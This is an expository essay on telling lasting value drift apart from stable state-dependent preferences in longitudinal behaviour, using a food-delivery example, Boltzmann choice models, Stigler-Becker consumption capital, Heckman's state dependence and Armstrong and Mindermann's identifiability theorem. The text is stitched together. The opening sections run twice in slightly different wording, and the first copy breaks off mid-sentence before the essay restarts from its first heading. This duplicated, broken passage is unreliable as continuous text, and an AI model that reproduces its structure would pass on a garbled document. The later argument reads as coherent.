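# Telling value drift apart from stable state-dependent values in longitudinal behavior

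## What it means for a value to change

People's choices and stated opinions shift over the years. Someone who used to cook every night now orders in, or someone who wanted lower taxes now wants better hospitals. One explanation is value drift, a lasting change in how a person ranks the same options in the same circumstances. The other main explanation is that the person's circumstances have changed but they still rank options by the same rule. Researchers try to separate the two by following the same people over time. They either run panel studies, in which they question or observe people at several dates called waves, or use records of repeated choices. The word "drift" implies no criticism, since it covers becoming more generous as well as becoming meaner.

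### Values, preferences, choices and states

Psychologists use "value" for something broad. Schwartz (2022) lists six features that all values share, including that they are desirable goals that motivate action, serve as standards, and "transcend specific actions and situations". This breadth separates values from attitudes and norms, which usually concern a particular act or object.

A preference is narrower than a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is a state of mind, whereas a choice is an action, and one can occur without the other. People prefer some lottery outcomes to others without being able to choose between them, and they sometimes choose out of tradition or moral commitment, against their own comfort. So a choice is evidence about a preference, and fairly indirect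 evidence about a value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences derive from values and reasons. A parent who values time with the children may prefer delivered food on a hectic evening and cooking together on a quiet one, so the same value can lead to opposite preferences.

The person's state differs between those evenings. The state is their condition and surroundings at the moment of choice, such as hunger, income, workload and company. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) write a person's momentary satisfaction as u(c, s), where c is consumption and s is the state. The state can include outside influences, such as peer pressure or a swing in serotonin that alters mood. It can also include the person's own past, as when earlier drug use sets the current level of addiction.

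The terminology is confusing because what is called a change in tastes or preferences can leave the function u the same. Loewenstein and his co-authors call a change in s a change in "tastes", and a lecturer in a 2020 MIT OpenCourseWare course counts short-term fluctuations, under the name "state-dependent preferences", among the ways preferences change.

### The two hypotheses

If values are stable but state-dependent, a single function u(option, state) ranks the options at every date, and the ranking changes only when the state does. If values drift, the function also depends on the date, written u_t(option, state). For at least one state, the ranking must change and stay changed, so a temporary craving does not count as drift.

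In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2012) show that a person's preferences can reverse under a fixed rule. In their model, the properties of the options that currently matter to a person make up the person's "motivational state", and a stable "weighing relation" ranks combinations of properties. In their example, a person choosing between cakes ranks sweet and healthy together above healthy alone, healthy alone above sweet alone, and sweet alone above neither. When both properties matter, the person prefers a healthy, unsweetened cake to a sweet, unhealthy one. When only sweetness matters, this preference reverses, though the weighing relation stays the same.

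Dietrich and List respond to the worry that such a model could explain anything. They say it becomes testable once someone commits to a hypothesis about which motivational states are possible, which observable situations bring them on, or how the person weighs properties. For example, if at most three properties can matter at once, the person can never sort the options into more than eight levels (two to the power three). Longitudinal studies rely most on the second kind of hypothesis, which ties the motivational state to something an observer can see.

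Real people also choose inconsistently, so the hypotheses need a rule that turns rankings into frequencies. A common one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and criticize, is Boltzmann rationality: the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). With β at zero the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option ever more reliably. For two options this reduces to

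P(order) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the utility of ordering minus the utility of cooking.

### A worked example

Take an invented person who orders delivered food on 20% of calm evenings and 70% of busy ones. If b is the share of evenings that are busy, then

overall rate = (1 − b) × calm rate + b × busy rate.

With one evening in five busy, the overall rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%. A year later it is 60%. The table shows two histories that lead to 60% and a third in which the overall rate doesn't change.

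| | Busy evenings | Orders when calm | Orders when busy | Orders overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Busier calendar, same values | 80% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Same calendar, changed values | 20% | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| Busier calendar, weaker taste for delivery | 80% | 10% | 35% | 30% |

An observer who has only the totals can't tell whether the calendar got busier or the values changed, and would miss the weaker taste for delivery. The observer can tell these cases apart only from the rates within each kind of evening.

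Both changes can happen at once. Suppose the calendar fills up to 80% busy and the calm and busy rates also rise to 50% and 100%. The overall rate is then 90%, with 30 points of the increase coming from the calendar and 30 from the rates. The increase divides cleanly because both rates rose by the same 30 points. If the busy rate had risen more than the calm one, part of the increase would have come from the two changes jointly, and any way of dividing that part between them would be a convention.

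A change in β, meaning that the person has become more or less careful about choosing, can't by itself produce the changed-values row. Raising β pushes both rates away from 50%, and lowering it pulls both towards 50%. In that row the calm rate moved to 50% while the busy rate moved further from it, so if the choice rule holds, the utilities themselves must have shifted. (The rule never yields exactly 100%, so that figure means only that no exceptions were observed.) The order of the options changed only on calm evenings, where cooking used to rank first and now ties with delivery. On busy evenings delivery was already ahead and extended its lead. Both kinds of change affect choice rates, and most empirical work counts both as changes in value.

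### What else changes behavior

Even when the within-state rates have moved, four rival explanations remain before anyone can speak of drift.

The most mundane explanation for a change in behavior is a change in prices or available options. If the app halves its delivery fee, or a decent restaurant opens nearby, ordering in is no longer the same option, even though it has the same name. The person may order more often on both calm and busy evenings while still ranking "a $20 meal, delivered" against "pasta at home" as before.

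Beliefs are a harder rival, because they sit inside the person just as values do. The *Preferences* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates belief-driven from valuational change. A person who thinks fluoride prevents cavities prefers fluoride toothpaste, and may drop that preference on ceasing to believe it, without caring any less about teeth. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's model of such cases, the utility of each fully described possible world stays fixed, and only the probabilities move. A person who simply tires of one mustard and takes to another has changed the evaluation itself. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changes in prices and income, could account even for addiction and fashion. The encyclopedia's authors doubt that this stretches to every case. They point to behavior that follows hormones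 and age, and to people's own memory of having outgrown what they once loved. The age and hormone evidence seems to me weaker than it looks as evidence for *drift*, since

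## What it means for a value to change

People's choices and stated opinions shift over the years. Someone who used to cook every night now orders in, and someone who wanted lower taxes now wants better hospitals. One explanation is value drift, a lasting change in how a person ranks the same options in the same circumstances. The other main explanation is that the person's circumstances have changed but their rule for ranking options has not. Researchers try to separate the two by following the same people over time, either in panel studies, which question or observe them at several dates called waves, or in records of repeated choices. "Drift" is a neutral term that covers becoming more generous as well as becoming meaner.

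### Values, preferences, choices and states

Psychologists use "value" for something broad. Schwartz (2022) lists six features that all values share, including that they are desirable goals that motivate action, that they serve as standards, and that they "transcend specific actions and situations". That last feature separates values from attitudes and norms, which usually concern a particular act or object.

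A preference is narrower than a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as "A prefers X to Y". A preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action, so a person can have one without the other. People prefer some lottery outcomes to others without being able to choose between them, and they sometimes choose out of tradition or moral commitment, against their own comfort. A choice is therefore evidence about a preference, and fairly indirect evidence about a value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences derive from values and reasons. One value can lead to opposite preferences in different circumstances. For example, a parent who values time with the children may prefer delivered food on a hectic evening and cooking together on a quiet one.

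The person's state differs between those evenings. A state is the person's condition and surroundings at the moment of choice, such as hunger, income, workload and company. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) write a person's momentary utility as u(c, s), where c is what the person consumes and s is the state. The state can include outside influences, such as peer pressure or a swing in serotonin that alters mood. It can also include the effects of the person's own past, such as a current level of addiction set by earlier drug use.

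The terminology is confusing because sources can describe tastes or preferences as changing even when the function u stays the same. Loewenstein and his co-authors call a movement in s a change in "tastes", and a lecturer in a 2020 MIT OpenCourseWare course counts short-term fluctuations, under the name "state-dependent preferences", among the ways preferences change.

### The two hypotheses

If values are stable but state-dependent, a single function u(option, state) ranks the options at every date. The ranking may change from one evening to the next, but only because the state changed. If values drift, the function itself changes over time and is written u_t(option, state). For at least one state, the later ranking differs from the earlier one and the difference persists, so a passing craving doesn't count as drift.

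Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, show that a person's preferences can reverse while the rule that generates them stays fixed. In their model, a person's "motivational state" is the set of properties that currently matter to them, and they ignore the rest. A stable "weighing relation" ranks combinations of properties. In their example, a person choosing between cakes ranks sweet and healthy above healthy alone, healthy alone above sweet alone, and sweet alone above neither. While both properties matter, the person prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet, unhealthy one. Once only sweetness matters, they prefer the sweet, unhealthy cake, even though the weighing relation hasn't changed.

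Dietrich and List argue that such a model becomes testable once someone commits to a hypothesis about which motivational states are possible, which observable situations bring them on, or how the person weighs properties. Without such a hypothesis, the model might be able to explain any behavior. For instance, if at most three properties can matter at once, the person can never sort the options into more than eight levels (2³). Longitudinal studies rely mostly on the link between motivational states and observable situations.

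Real people also choose inconsistently, so the hypotheses need a rule that turns rankings into frequencies. A common one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and criticize, is Boltzmann rationality: the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). With β at zero the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option ever more reliably. For two options this reduces to

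P(order) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the utility of ordering minus the utility of cooking.

### A worked example

Take an invented person who orders delivered food on 20% of calm evenings and 70% of busy ones. If b is the share of evenings that are busy, then

overall rate = (1 − b) × calm rate + b × busy rate.

If one evening in five is busy, the overall rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%. A year later, it is 60%. The table shows two histories that end at 60% and one in which the overall rate stays at 30%.

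| | Busy evenings | Orders when calm | Orders when busy | Orders overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Busier calendar, same values | 80% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Same calendar, changed values | 20% | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| Busier calendar, weaker taste for delivery | 80% | 10% | 35% | 30% |

An observer who has only the totals can't tell whether the calendar got busier or the values changed, and would miss the weaker taste for delivery. Telling these cases apart requires the rates within each kind of evening.

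Both changes can happen at once. Suppose the calendar goes to 80% busy and the rates also rise, to 50% in calm periods and 100% in busy ones. The overall rate is then 90%, and of the 60-point increase, 30 points come from the calendar and 30 from the rates. The increase divides cleanly because both rates rose by the same amount. If the busy rate had risen more than the calm one, part of the increase would have come from the two changes jointly, and any way of dividing that part between them would be a convention.

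A change in β alone, which would mean the person had become more or less careful about choosing, can't produce the changed-values row. Raising β moves both rates away from 50%, and lowering it moves both towards 50%. In that row the calm rate moved to 50% while the busy rate moved further from it, so if the rule holds, the utilities must have changed. The rule never yields exactly 100%, so that figure means only that no exceptions were observed. The *order* of the options changed only on calm evenings, where cooking used to come first and now ties with delivery. On busy evenings delivery was already ahead and extended its lead. Choice rates reflect both changes in order and changes in the size of a lead.

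### What else changes behavior

Even when the within-state rates have moved, four rival explanations remain: prices and available options, beliefs, habit effects and measurement error.

Changes in prices and options are the most ordinary reason for behavior to change while values stay the same. If the app halves its delivery fee, or a decent restaurant opens nearby, "ordering delivery" is no longer the same option, though it has the same name. The person may order more often on both calm and busy evenings, yet still rank "a $20 meal, delivered" against "pasta at home" as they did before.

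Changes in belief are harder to rule out, because beliefs are internal to the person, as values are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes belief-driven from valuational changes in preference. A person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they think fluoride prevents cavities may drop that preference if they stop believing it, while caring just as much about their teeth. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's model of such cases, the utility of each fully described possible world stays fixed and only the probabilities change. A person who simply tires of one mustard and comes to prefer another has changed how they value the mustards themselves.

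The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even addiction and fashion could be explained by stable preferences combined with changing beliefs and prices. The encyclopedia entry lists evidence against this view, including behavior that changes with hormones and age, and people's memories of outgrowing things they once loved. Hormones are weak evidence for drift, though, because a hormone level can just as well count as part of the state.

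One kind of mistaken belief deserves separate mention because it makes people abandon their own plans. Loewenstein and his co-authors report an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Some workers chose while hungry and some just after lunch, and the delivery time was likewise one at which they could expect to be hungry or full. These are the shares who picked an unhealthy snack:

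| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers allowed for next week's hunger, but their current hunger also influenced their predictions. Loewenstein and colleagues model the predicted utility of consuming c as (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′), where s is the future state, s′ is the present state, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias. Someone with a large α will keep making plans and dropping them. To an observer, this looks like changing values, even though u stays fixed.

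Measurement error is whatever part of an answer or choice reflects neither values nor state, such as the effect of a misread question, a slip of the thumb, or randomness. It can be large in short records. At the starting point, a month contains about six busy evenings, so with a true rate of 70%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 19 percentage points (one standard deviation) through chance alone. A jump from 70% to 100% in a single month is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

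### Habit effects and the two meanings of "state dependence"

A habit effect is the influence of past choices on present ones. Econometricians call this "state dependence", a term easily confused with state-dependent values. Their "state" is the person's own history, such as having worked last year or bought this brand before, whereas the state in state-dependent values is the situation at the moment of choice.

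In econometrics, state dependence can be hard to tell apart from heterogeneity. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, observes that people who have experienced an event are often more likely to experience it again. The experience may have altered their preferences, prices or constraints, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or the dependence may be spurious, because past experience only reflects lasting, unmeasured differences between people (heterogeneity).

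The food example can easily produce the spurious kind. Suppose one neighbor orders on 20% of evenings and another on 60%, and neither has a habit. If their records are pooled, the chance of an order is 50% on the evening after an order and 33% on the evening after no order. Past orders seem to make new ones more likely, but only because most of the orders came from the second neighbor.

Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns. Each person draws a ball every period, and a red ball means that the event happens. If people hold different urns with fixed contents, past draws predict future ones only because they indicate which urn a person has. If each red draw adds more red balls, past draws affect future ones. Heckman also describes an urn whose contents are partly replaced at random after every draw, regardless of the color drawn. Past draws then predict future ones without affecting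 them, and the prediction weakens over time. Similarly, during a run of busy weeks, yesterday's order predicts today's because both fall in the same busy fortnight.

Data from a single date can't separate these mechanisms, so Heckman insists on histories of the same individuals. Using such histories to study married women's employment, he found that past work raised current employment among women beyond their childbearing years, even after allowing for lasting differences between them. Methods that accounted poorly for those differences greatly overstated the effect.

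A habit effect is sometimes a change in values. A saved address and card number mean the next order takes less effort, while a palate that has adjusted to restaurant salt is closer to a change in ranking. Loewenstein and colleagues would put the adjusted palate into s and leave u alone, which the mathematics allows. A practical test is to check whether the old ranking returns after the person stops ordering for a while. If it does, the habit behaved like a state; if the new ranking persists, it meets the definition of drift.

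### Lasting, changed, endorsed

People arguing about value change often conflate three questions: whether the person's behavior changed in a lasting way, whether their values changed, and whether they endorse the change.

A lasting change in behavior does not require a change in values. If the busier calendar comes from a permanent new job, the 60% rate may persist for a decade under the old function u. Values can also change without a visible change in behavior, as with the person whose fuller calendar hid a weaker taste for delivery.

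Whether people endorse their preferences is a separate question, and choice data provide little evidence about it. Philosophers study endorsement in terms of second-order preferences, meaning preferences about one's own preferences. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for models that distinguish things most people would recognize as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, from tastes, passing fads and addictions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition as ways preferences change. (Their "drift" is one cause among several, while value drift in the broad sense is a lasting change in ranking from any cause.) Learning and reflection give some reason to trust the later preference over the earlier one. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that in what they call genuine value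 change, the new preferences are in no sense better informed or more rational than the old.

Anyone who acts on another person's behalf has to judge whether that person's values have changed, as when a partner, a carer or an AI assistant decides whether to set up a standing dinner order. If a busy calendar explains why the person now orders dinner on 60% of evenings, the standing order should lapse when work calms down, because they will go back to ordering on 30%. If their values changed, canceling it then would be a mistake.

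Even when a person's values are stable, a helper must still decide which moment's preferences to serve. *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict* (2021) points out that economists give opposite answers. When the worry is temptation, they traditionally side with the person at the time of decision, but when preferences depend on the person's state, they side with the person at the time of consumption. A hungry worker choosing next week's snack could get the apple or the chocolate bar, depending on which description the helper adopts.

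## Why behavior alone cannot settle the question

In the food-delivery example, the observer distinguished a busier calendar from changed values by comparing order rates over time, separately for calm and busy evenings. That works only if two calm evenings a year apart count as the same state. A record of choices can't establish that they do, and an analyst who defines the state in enough detail can describe any history of behavior as the product of fixed values.

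### The equivalence

Suppose a person's values really do drift, so that a different function u_t(option) ranks the options at each date t. Now let the date itself be the state, and define

U(option, t) = u_t(option).

The fixed function U ranks the options at every date exactly as the drifting function u_t does, so the drift can be described as a fixed rule applied to a changing state. The reverse is also possible. Given a fixed U(option, state) and a sequence of states s_1, s_2 and so on, defining u_t(option) = U(option, s_t) gives a drifting function that doesn't mention states.

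The state can include the person's whole history instead of the date, which avoids the objection that dates don't cause anything. Let h_t be everything that has happened to the person up to date t. This history grows every day, so no two dates share the same one, and U(option, h_t) = u_t(option) is again a valid fixed function.

More behavioral data can't distinguish the two descriptions, because both assign the same utilities at every date. They therefore assign the same probability to every possible record of behavior under Boltzmann rationality, or any other rule that turns utilities into choices.

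A change in preferences can be rewritten as fixed state-dependent values unless the same state recurs with a different ranking of the options. For example, if the state is just "calm", and a person preferred cooking on calm evenings last year but prefers delivery on calm evenings now, no fixed U(option, calm) fits both preferences. A test for drift therefore needs a description of the state that is coarse enough to recur. If the description includes the date, no state ever recurs, and value drift becomes impossible by definition.

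*Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016), a survey of how economists handle unstable preferences, calls the stability of preferences "a matter of definition". When behavior changes, an economist can say that the utility function changed, or can find something else that changed over the same period and add it to the function. An economist who finds nothing can still suppose that some unobservable factor changed.

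### Stable tastes as a rule of method

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed a research program that treats tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. They admitted that no direct proof of this assumption is possible and offered it as a rule of method, to be judged by its "comparative analytical productivities". They argued that economists stop investigating when they attribute a change in behavior to a change in taste, and that ruling out this explanation makes them keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

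Their main device was to move the change out of the utility function and into a kind of household production. In their account people don't get utility directly from the goods they buy. They use goods, time and skill to produce what they actually want, such as music appreciation, and the skill grows or shrinks with use. Stigler and Becker called the accumulated skill "consumption capital". For music the set-up is

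- utility = U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else;
- M depends on t_m, the time spent on music, and S_m, the person's music capital;
- S_m depends on past values of M and on education.

The utility function U stays fixed throughout, but the shadow price of appreciation changes. This price is the cost to the person of producing one more unit. It equals the wage divided by the extra appreciation that an extra hour yields, minus the value of the listening time that today's appreciation will save later. A practiced listener who gets twice as much out of an hour faces roughly half the price per unit, and so consumes more. An outsider would think the person had acquired a taste for music, although in the model only the shadow price has fallen.

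Heroin use instead depletes the capital, so each unit of euphoria takes more of the drug. If demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that people cut back little when it becomes more expensive, heroin use rises even as the euphoria falls.

The same device can account for the changed-values row of the delivery example, in which the calm-evening order rate rose from 20% to 50%. Suppose that after a year of ordering in, the person is out of practice, and a dinner that used to take 40 minutes to cook now takes an hour. At $20 an hour, the labor in a home-cooked meal now costs $20 instead of about $13. The person values a good dinner exactly as before but has lost some of the skill needed to make one.

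### Objections to the rule, and the reply

Jacobs quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's 1989 objection that saying listening changes music's power to relax us "does not appear radically different" from saying that it changes our taste for music. The algebra supports this. Substituting the production function into the utility function gives U(M(t_m, S_m), Z), which is some function V(t_m, Z; S_m) that ranks hours of music against other things and shifts as S_m grows. One can assign S_m to the listener's skill or to the listener's taste by grouping the terms differently. Stigler and Becker came close to granting this when they noted that one could equally say exposure raises the marginal utility of time spent on music. Joel Sobel added in 2005 that the modeler is free to choose the levels of capital and the form of the production functions, which in Jacobs's view makes the bare approach practically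 irrefutable.

Jacobs reports that Gordon Winston, Thomas Schelling and George Akerlof found the theory's account of addiction hard to reconcile with addicts who check themselves into clinics, since someone who is maximizing a stable utility function should be content with the result. Becker replied in 1992 that addicts may have gambled rationally and lost, because they couldn't know how strongly one more dose would hook them. This reply is consistent, but it defends the theory by adding another quantity that nobody observes.

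*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) examines how much a fixed-taste theory can explain once beliefs can change. It compares three models. In classical conditioning, preferences change only because of new information, while the person's fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed. In Jeffrey conditioning, prior beliefs can also change, and in generalized conditioning, fundamental desires can change too. Bradley argues that keeping desires fixed may require assumptions about changing beliefs that are as ad hoc, and as poorly supported by evidence, as the changes in taste they replace.

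A change in belief can affect behavior in the same way as a change in desire. Suppose someone values cooking at 5, a good restaurant meal at 10 and a bad one at 0, and thinks 40% of deliveries are good. Ordering is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so they cook. If they come to believe that 60% are good, ordering is worth 6 and they order. But ordering is also worth 6 if they still believe 40% are good and now value a good restaurant meal at 15. Either change leads them to order instead of cook. A choice between a guaranteed good restaurant meal and something they value at 12 would distinguish the two changes, because they would choose the meal only if they valued it at 15, but they may never face such a choice in ordinary life.

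Stigler and Becker answered the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that the rule should be judged by the explanations it yields. Taste changes, they argued, come with "endless degrees of freedom", whereas prices and incomes have to obey the laws of demand. They used the rule to predict that a tax would reduce addicts' use only slightly if the good is harmfully addictive, but substantially if it is beneficially addictive. They also predicted that a permanent change in the environment would alter the behavior of the young more than that of the old, even if both have the same preferences, because older people have more capital tied up in the old ways and fewer years to recover a new investment.

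This defense is fair when someone can measure the capital separately. For example, timing the person in the kitchen would show whether they have become slower at cooking, and if they haven't, the rusty-cook explanation loses support. When the only sign of the capital is the behavior it is supposed to explain, the defense is weak. Even at its best, it supports only a method for doing economics. Someone who adopts the rule assumes before looking at anyone's choices that there will be no drift, so the rule's successes in price theory aren't evidence that a particular person's values stayed the same.

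### Assumptions that restore a test

As Dietrich and List say of their own model, the theory becomes testable once someone commits to which situations matter. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2014), which tested the Stigler-Becker framework with a randomized training program, spells out what such a commitment implies. Choices must stay the same while the state is unchanged, but they may or may not change when the state does. Only a change in behavior within an unchanged state therefore counts against stable preferences, and treating such a change as evidence of drift requires five assumptions.

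The record of the state has to be independent of the behavior. Dasgupta and colleagues call this the critical assumption, and they criticize earlier work that identified states through survey questionnaires, because people's reports of their circumstances may be biased or tied to their choices. Such a record can hide a change in values completely. Suppose that after someone's values change, they order in on 40 of 80 calm evenings, but log 30 of those 40 evenings as busy to excuse the order. Their diary then shows 10 orders on 50 calm evenings, which is 20%, the same rate as before the change. The choice can also affect the state itself, as when someone who has already decided to order stays later at the office. A work calendar kept by someone else avoids the false entries, but it would still count those late nights as busy.

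Telling drift from state-dependence also requires seeing the person in the same state again. If a promotion ends someone's calm evenings for good, nobody can find out how that person would now spend one. Parenthood, emigration and retirement also end earlier states for good, and these are the events after which people most want to know whether someone has changed.

Memory has to be limited, or no evening is ever like another. Suppose that tonight's choice depends on whether the evening is calm or busy and on what the person did on each of the last two evenings. That makes 2 × 2² = 8 distinct situations, and a year supplies about 46 evenings of each on average. If the last seven evenings matter, there are 256 situations and fewer than one and a half evenings for each. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, handle long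 memory by encoding the whole history in the state, which is fine for proving theorems and fatal for comparing like with like. The assumption fails whenever something distant still matters. One bout of food poisoning can keep a person off takeaway for years. (Models of habit usually compress the past into a single running total, which is a strong assumption of its own.)

An observer can distinguish drift from stable state-dependent values only if values change slowly relative to states. The observer estimates the calm-evening rate by averaging over time, and the average is meaningful only if the person's values stay roughly constant while calm and busy evenings alternate. If a documentary about delivery riders' pay changes someone's mind in an hour, halfway through the first period, that period's average mixes the old values with the new, and comparing it with a later period understates the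 change. The observer also can't separate drift from the effects of a state that lasts the whole observation period, such as a busy project.

Finally, some outside factor has to change the state without changing the values. Assigning late shifts by lottery comes close. The lottery makes evenings busy for reasons unrelated to how anyone feels about dinner, so the response to it shows the effect of busyness itself. Studies that deliberately change people's circumstances rely on this assumption. It fails if the late shift comes with colleagues who order in together every night and persuade the newcomer to share their view of cooking.

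Economists who study purchases make a similar trade-off. In *Prices versus Preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) treat prices as the recorded circumstances and calculate the smallest change in tastes that would make a series of purchases consistent with utility maximization. If prices alone can account for the purchases, that minimum is zero. Applying the method to tobacco, they found that more educated people had shifted further away from smoking than price changes explain. They write of "effective tastes", and the qualifier is needed because a method that records prices but not beliefs would attribute the difference to taste even if educated smokers had just been quicker to believe the health warnings.

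### How many evenings the test needs

Even if all five assumptions hold, chance limits what anyone can detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true calm-evening order rates in two periods and p̄ their average. For a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real change 80% of the time (statisticians write "5% significance, 80% power"), the standard approximation for the number of calm evenings needed in each period is

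n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

For rates of 20% and 50%, n is 39. At first, four evenings in five are calm, so the observer needs 49 evenings to collect 39 calm ones. Once the calendar fills up and only one evening in five is calm, collecting 39 takes 195 evenings, or more than six months.

| Change in the calm-evening rate | Calm evenings needed in each period | Evenings to wait if one in five is calm |
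|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 39 | 195 |
| 20% to 40% | 82 | 410 |
| 20% to 30% | 294 | 1,470 |

A long record from before the calendar filled up helps only to a limited extent. Even if the observer knew that the old rate was exactly 20%, detecting a rise to 50% would take about twenty calm evenings, and roughly a hundred evenings would pass before the observer had seen that many.

The formula also assumes that evenings are independent, and they seldom are. If orders on successive calm evenings have a correlation of 0.3, each evening adds less information, and the number of calm evenings needed rises by a factor of 1.3/0.7, to 73. With one evening in five calm, observing that many takes a year.

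The assumption that values change slowly is harder to defend when detecting a change takes years. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes four years of evenings after the calendar fills up, and few people's values can be relied on to stay the same for that long. A change is also harder to detect if it happens partway through a period. If the jump from 20% to 50% comes halfway through the first period, that period averages 35%, and telling 35% from 50% takes 170 calm evenings in each period instead of 39.

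### A hidden state that only rises

No sample is large enough if a relevant state is missing from the record and only ever moves one way. Suppose the person has a back condition that slowly worsens, so that standing at a stove hurts a little more every month, and nobody writes this down. Under Boltzmann rationality, the log-odds of ordering in (the logarithm of the chance of ordering divided by the chance of cooking) equal β times the utility advantage of ordering. Write

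log-odds of ordering = a + b × busy + c × h_t,

where "busy" is 1 on busy evenings and 0 on calm ones, h_t is the severity of the condition, and a, b and c are fixed. A rise in the calm-evening rate from 20% to 50% moves the log-odds from −1.39 to 0. If the pain accounts for all of it, the same addition of 1.39 takes the busy-evening rate from 70% to about 90%.

Now take a person with a healthy back whose taste for cooking is fading. For them

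log-odds of ordering = a_t + b × busy,

and if a_t happens to equal a + c × h_t, the two people have the same order rates on every kind of evening at every date. A longer record pins down the 50% and the 90% more precisely without favoring either account.

The equivalence argument applies again when the data never show the same state twice. A quantity that always rises takes each value only once, so each value identifies a single time, and a fixed function of that quantity can reproduce any drift. Age, accumulated injury and professional experience all behave this way, as does consumption capital while it keeps growing.

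A state that rises and then falls is much easier to tell apart from value drift. If the back recovers over the summer and the calm-evening rate drops to 20%, fading taste was the wrong explanation. If the rate stays at 50% after the recovery, pain can't be what is keeping it there. Either conclusion requires someone to know that the back recovered. While the condition is still getting worse, recording its severity doesn't separate the two explanations, because the observer has mild pain only in the early months and severe pain only in the late ones. Data from other patients who reached the same severity at different dates could fill the gap, but this adds the assumption that pain affects their cooking in the same way.

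### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Suppose the five assumptions hold, no hidden state affects the choices, and the calm-evening rate has truly risen from 20% to 50%. The person may still want home-cooked dinners as much as ever but have become worse at remembering to shop. Jacobs points out more generally that economists can only test together whether preferences are stable and whether choices are rational. If choices fail that test, the person's preferences may have changed, the person may have chosen badly, or both.

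Armstrong and Mindermann formalized this worry as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns a score to each action in each state, and a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into behavior and includes all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The result is a policy p(R) = π, which specifies what the person does in every state. The observer already knows π perfectly, so has nothing left to learn from watching, and must infer p and R from it.

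Behavior alone cannot show that values have drifted, because for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R. One such planner ignores R and always outputs π. Applied to last year's policy and again to this year's, this result implies that any change in behavior is compatible with the same R and two different planners. The β argument from the delivery example ruled out mere carelessness, but it assumed a Boltzmann planner. It does not rule out a planner under which the agent forgets the shopping more and more often and so has to order in, which raises the order rate on calm and busy evenings alike.

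The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, and the surprise in the paper is that this doesn't help. Three absurd accounts of a person all fit the behavior perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function | The person, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and outputs the observed behavior | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and acts mechanically |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they do, at every moment |
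| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Detests everything they do and always picks the worst |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. In any pair that fits the behavior, applying the planner to the reward function produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The absurd accounts need only π and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum length in any reasonable programming language. A sensible account also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on informal arguments, that this makes it longer. They do prove that every sensible account has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and pursues it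 exactly backwards.

Their example of a mirror image is fairly realistic. Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a full house and calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confident play that his hand is better. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and the call fits both.

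People do tell such cases apart, and here they would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but argue that anyone reading her behavior that way is already using "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what conduct is roughly sensible, which observation alone can't supply. People often agree in their judgments of one another because they share many of these assumptions. Everyone rejects the three accounts in the table as absurd, but this doesn't count against the theorem, because nobody rejects them based on behavior alone.

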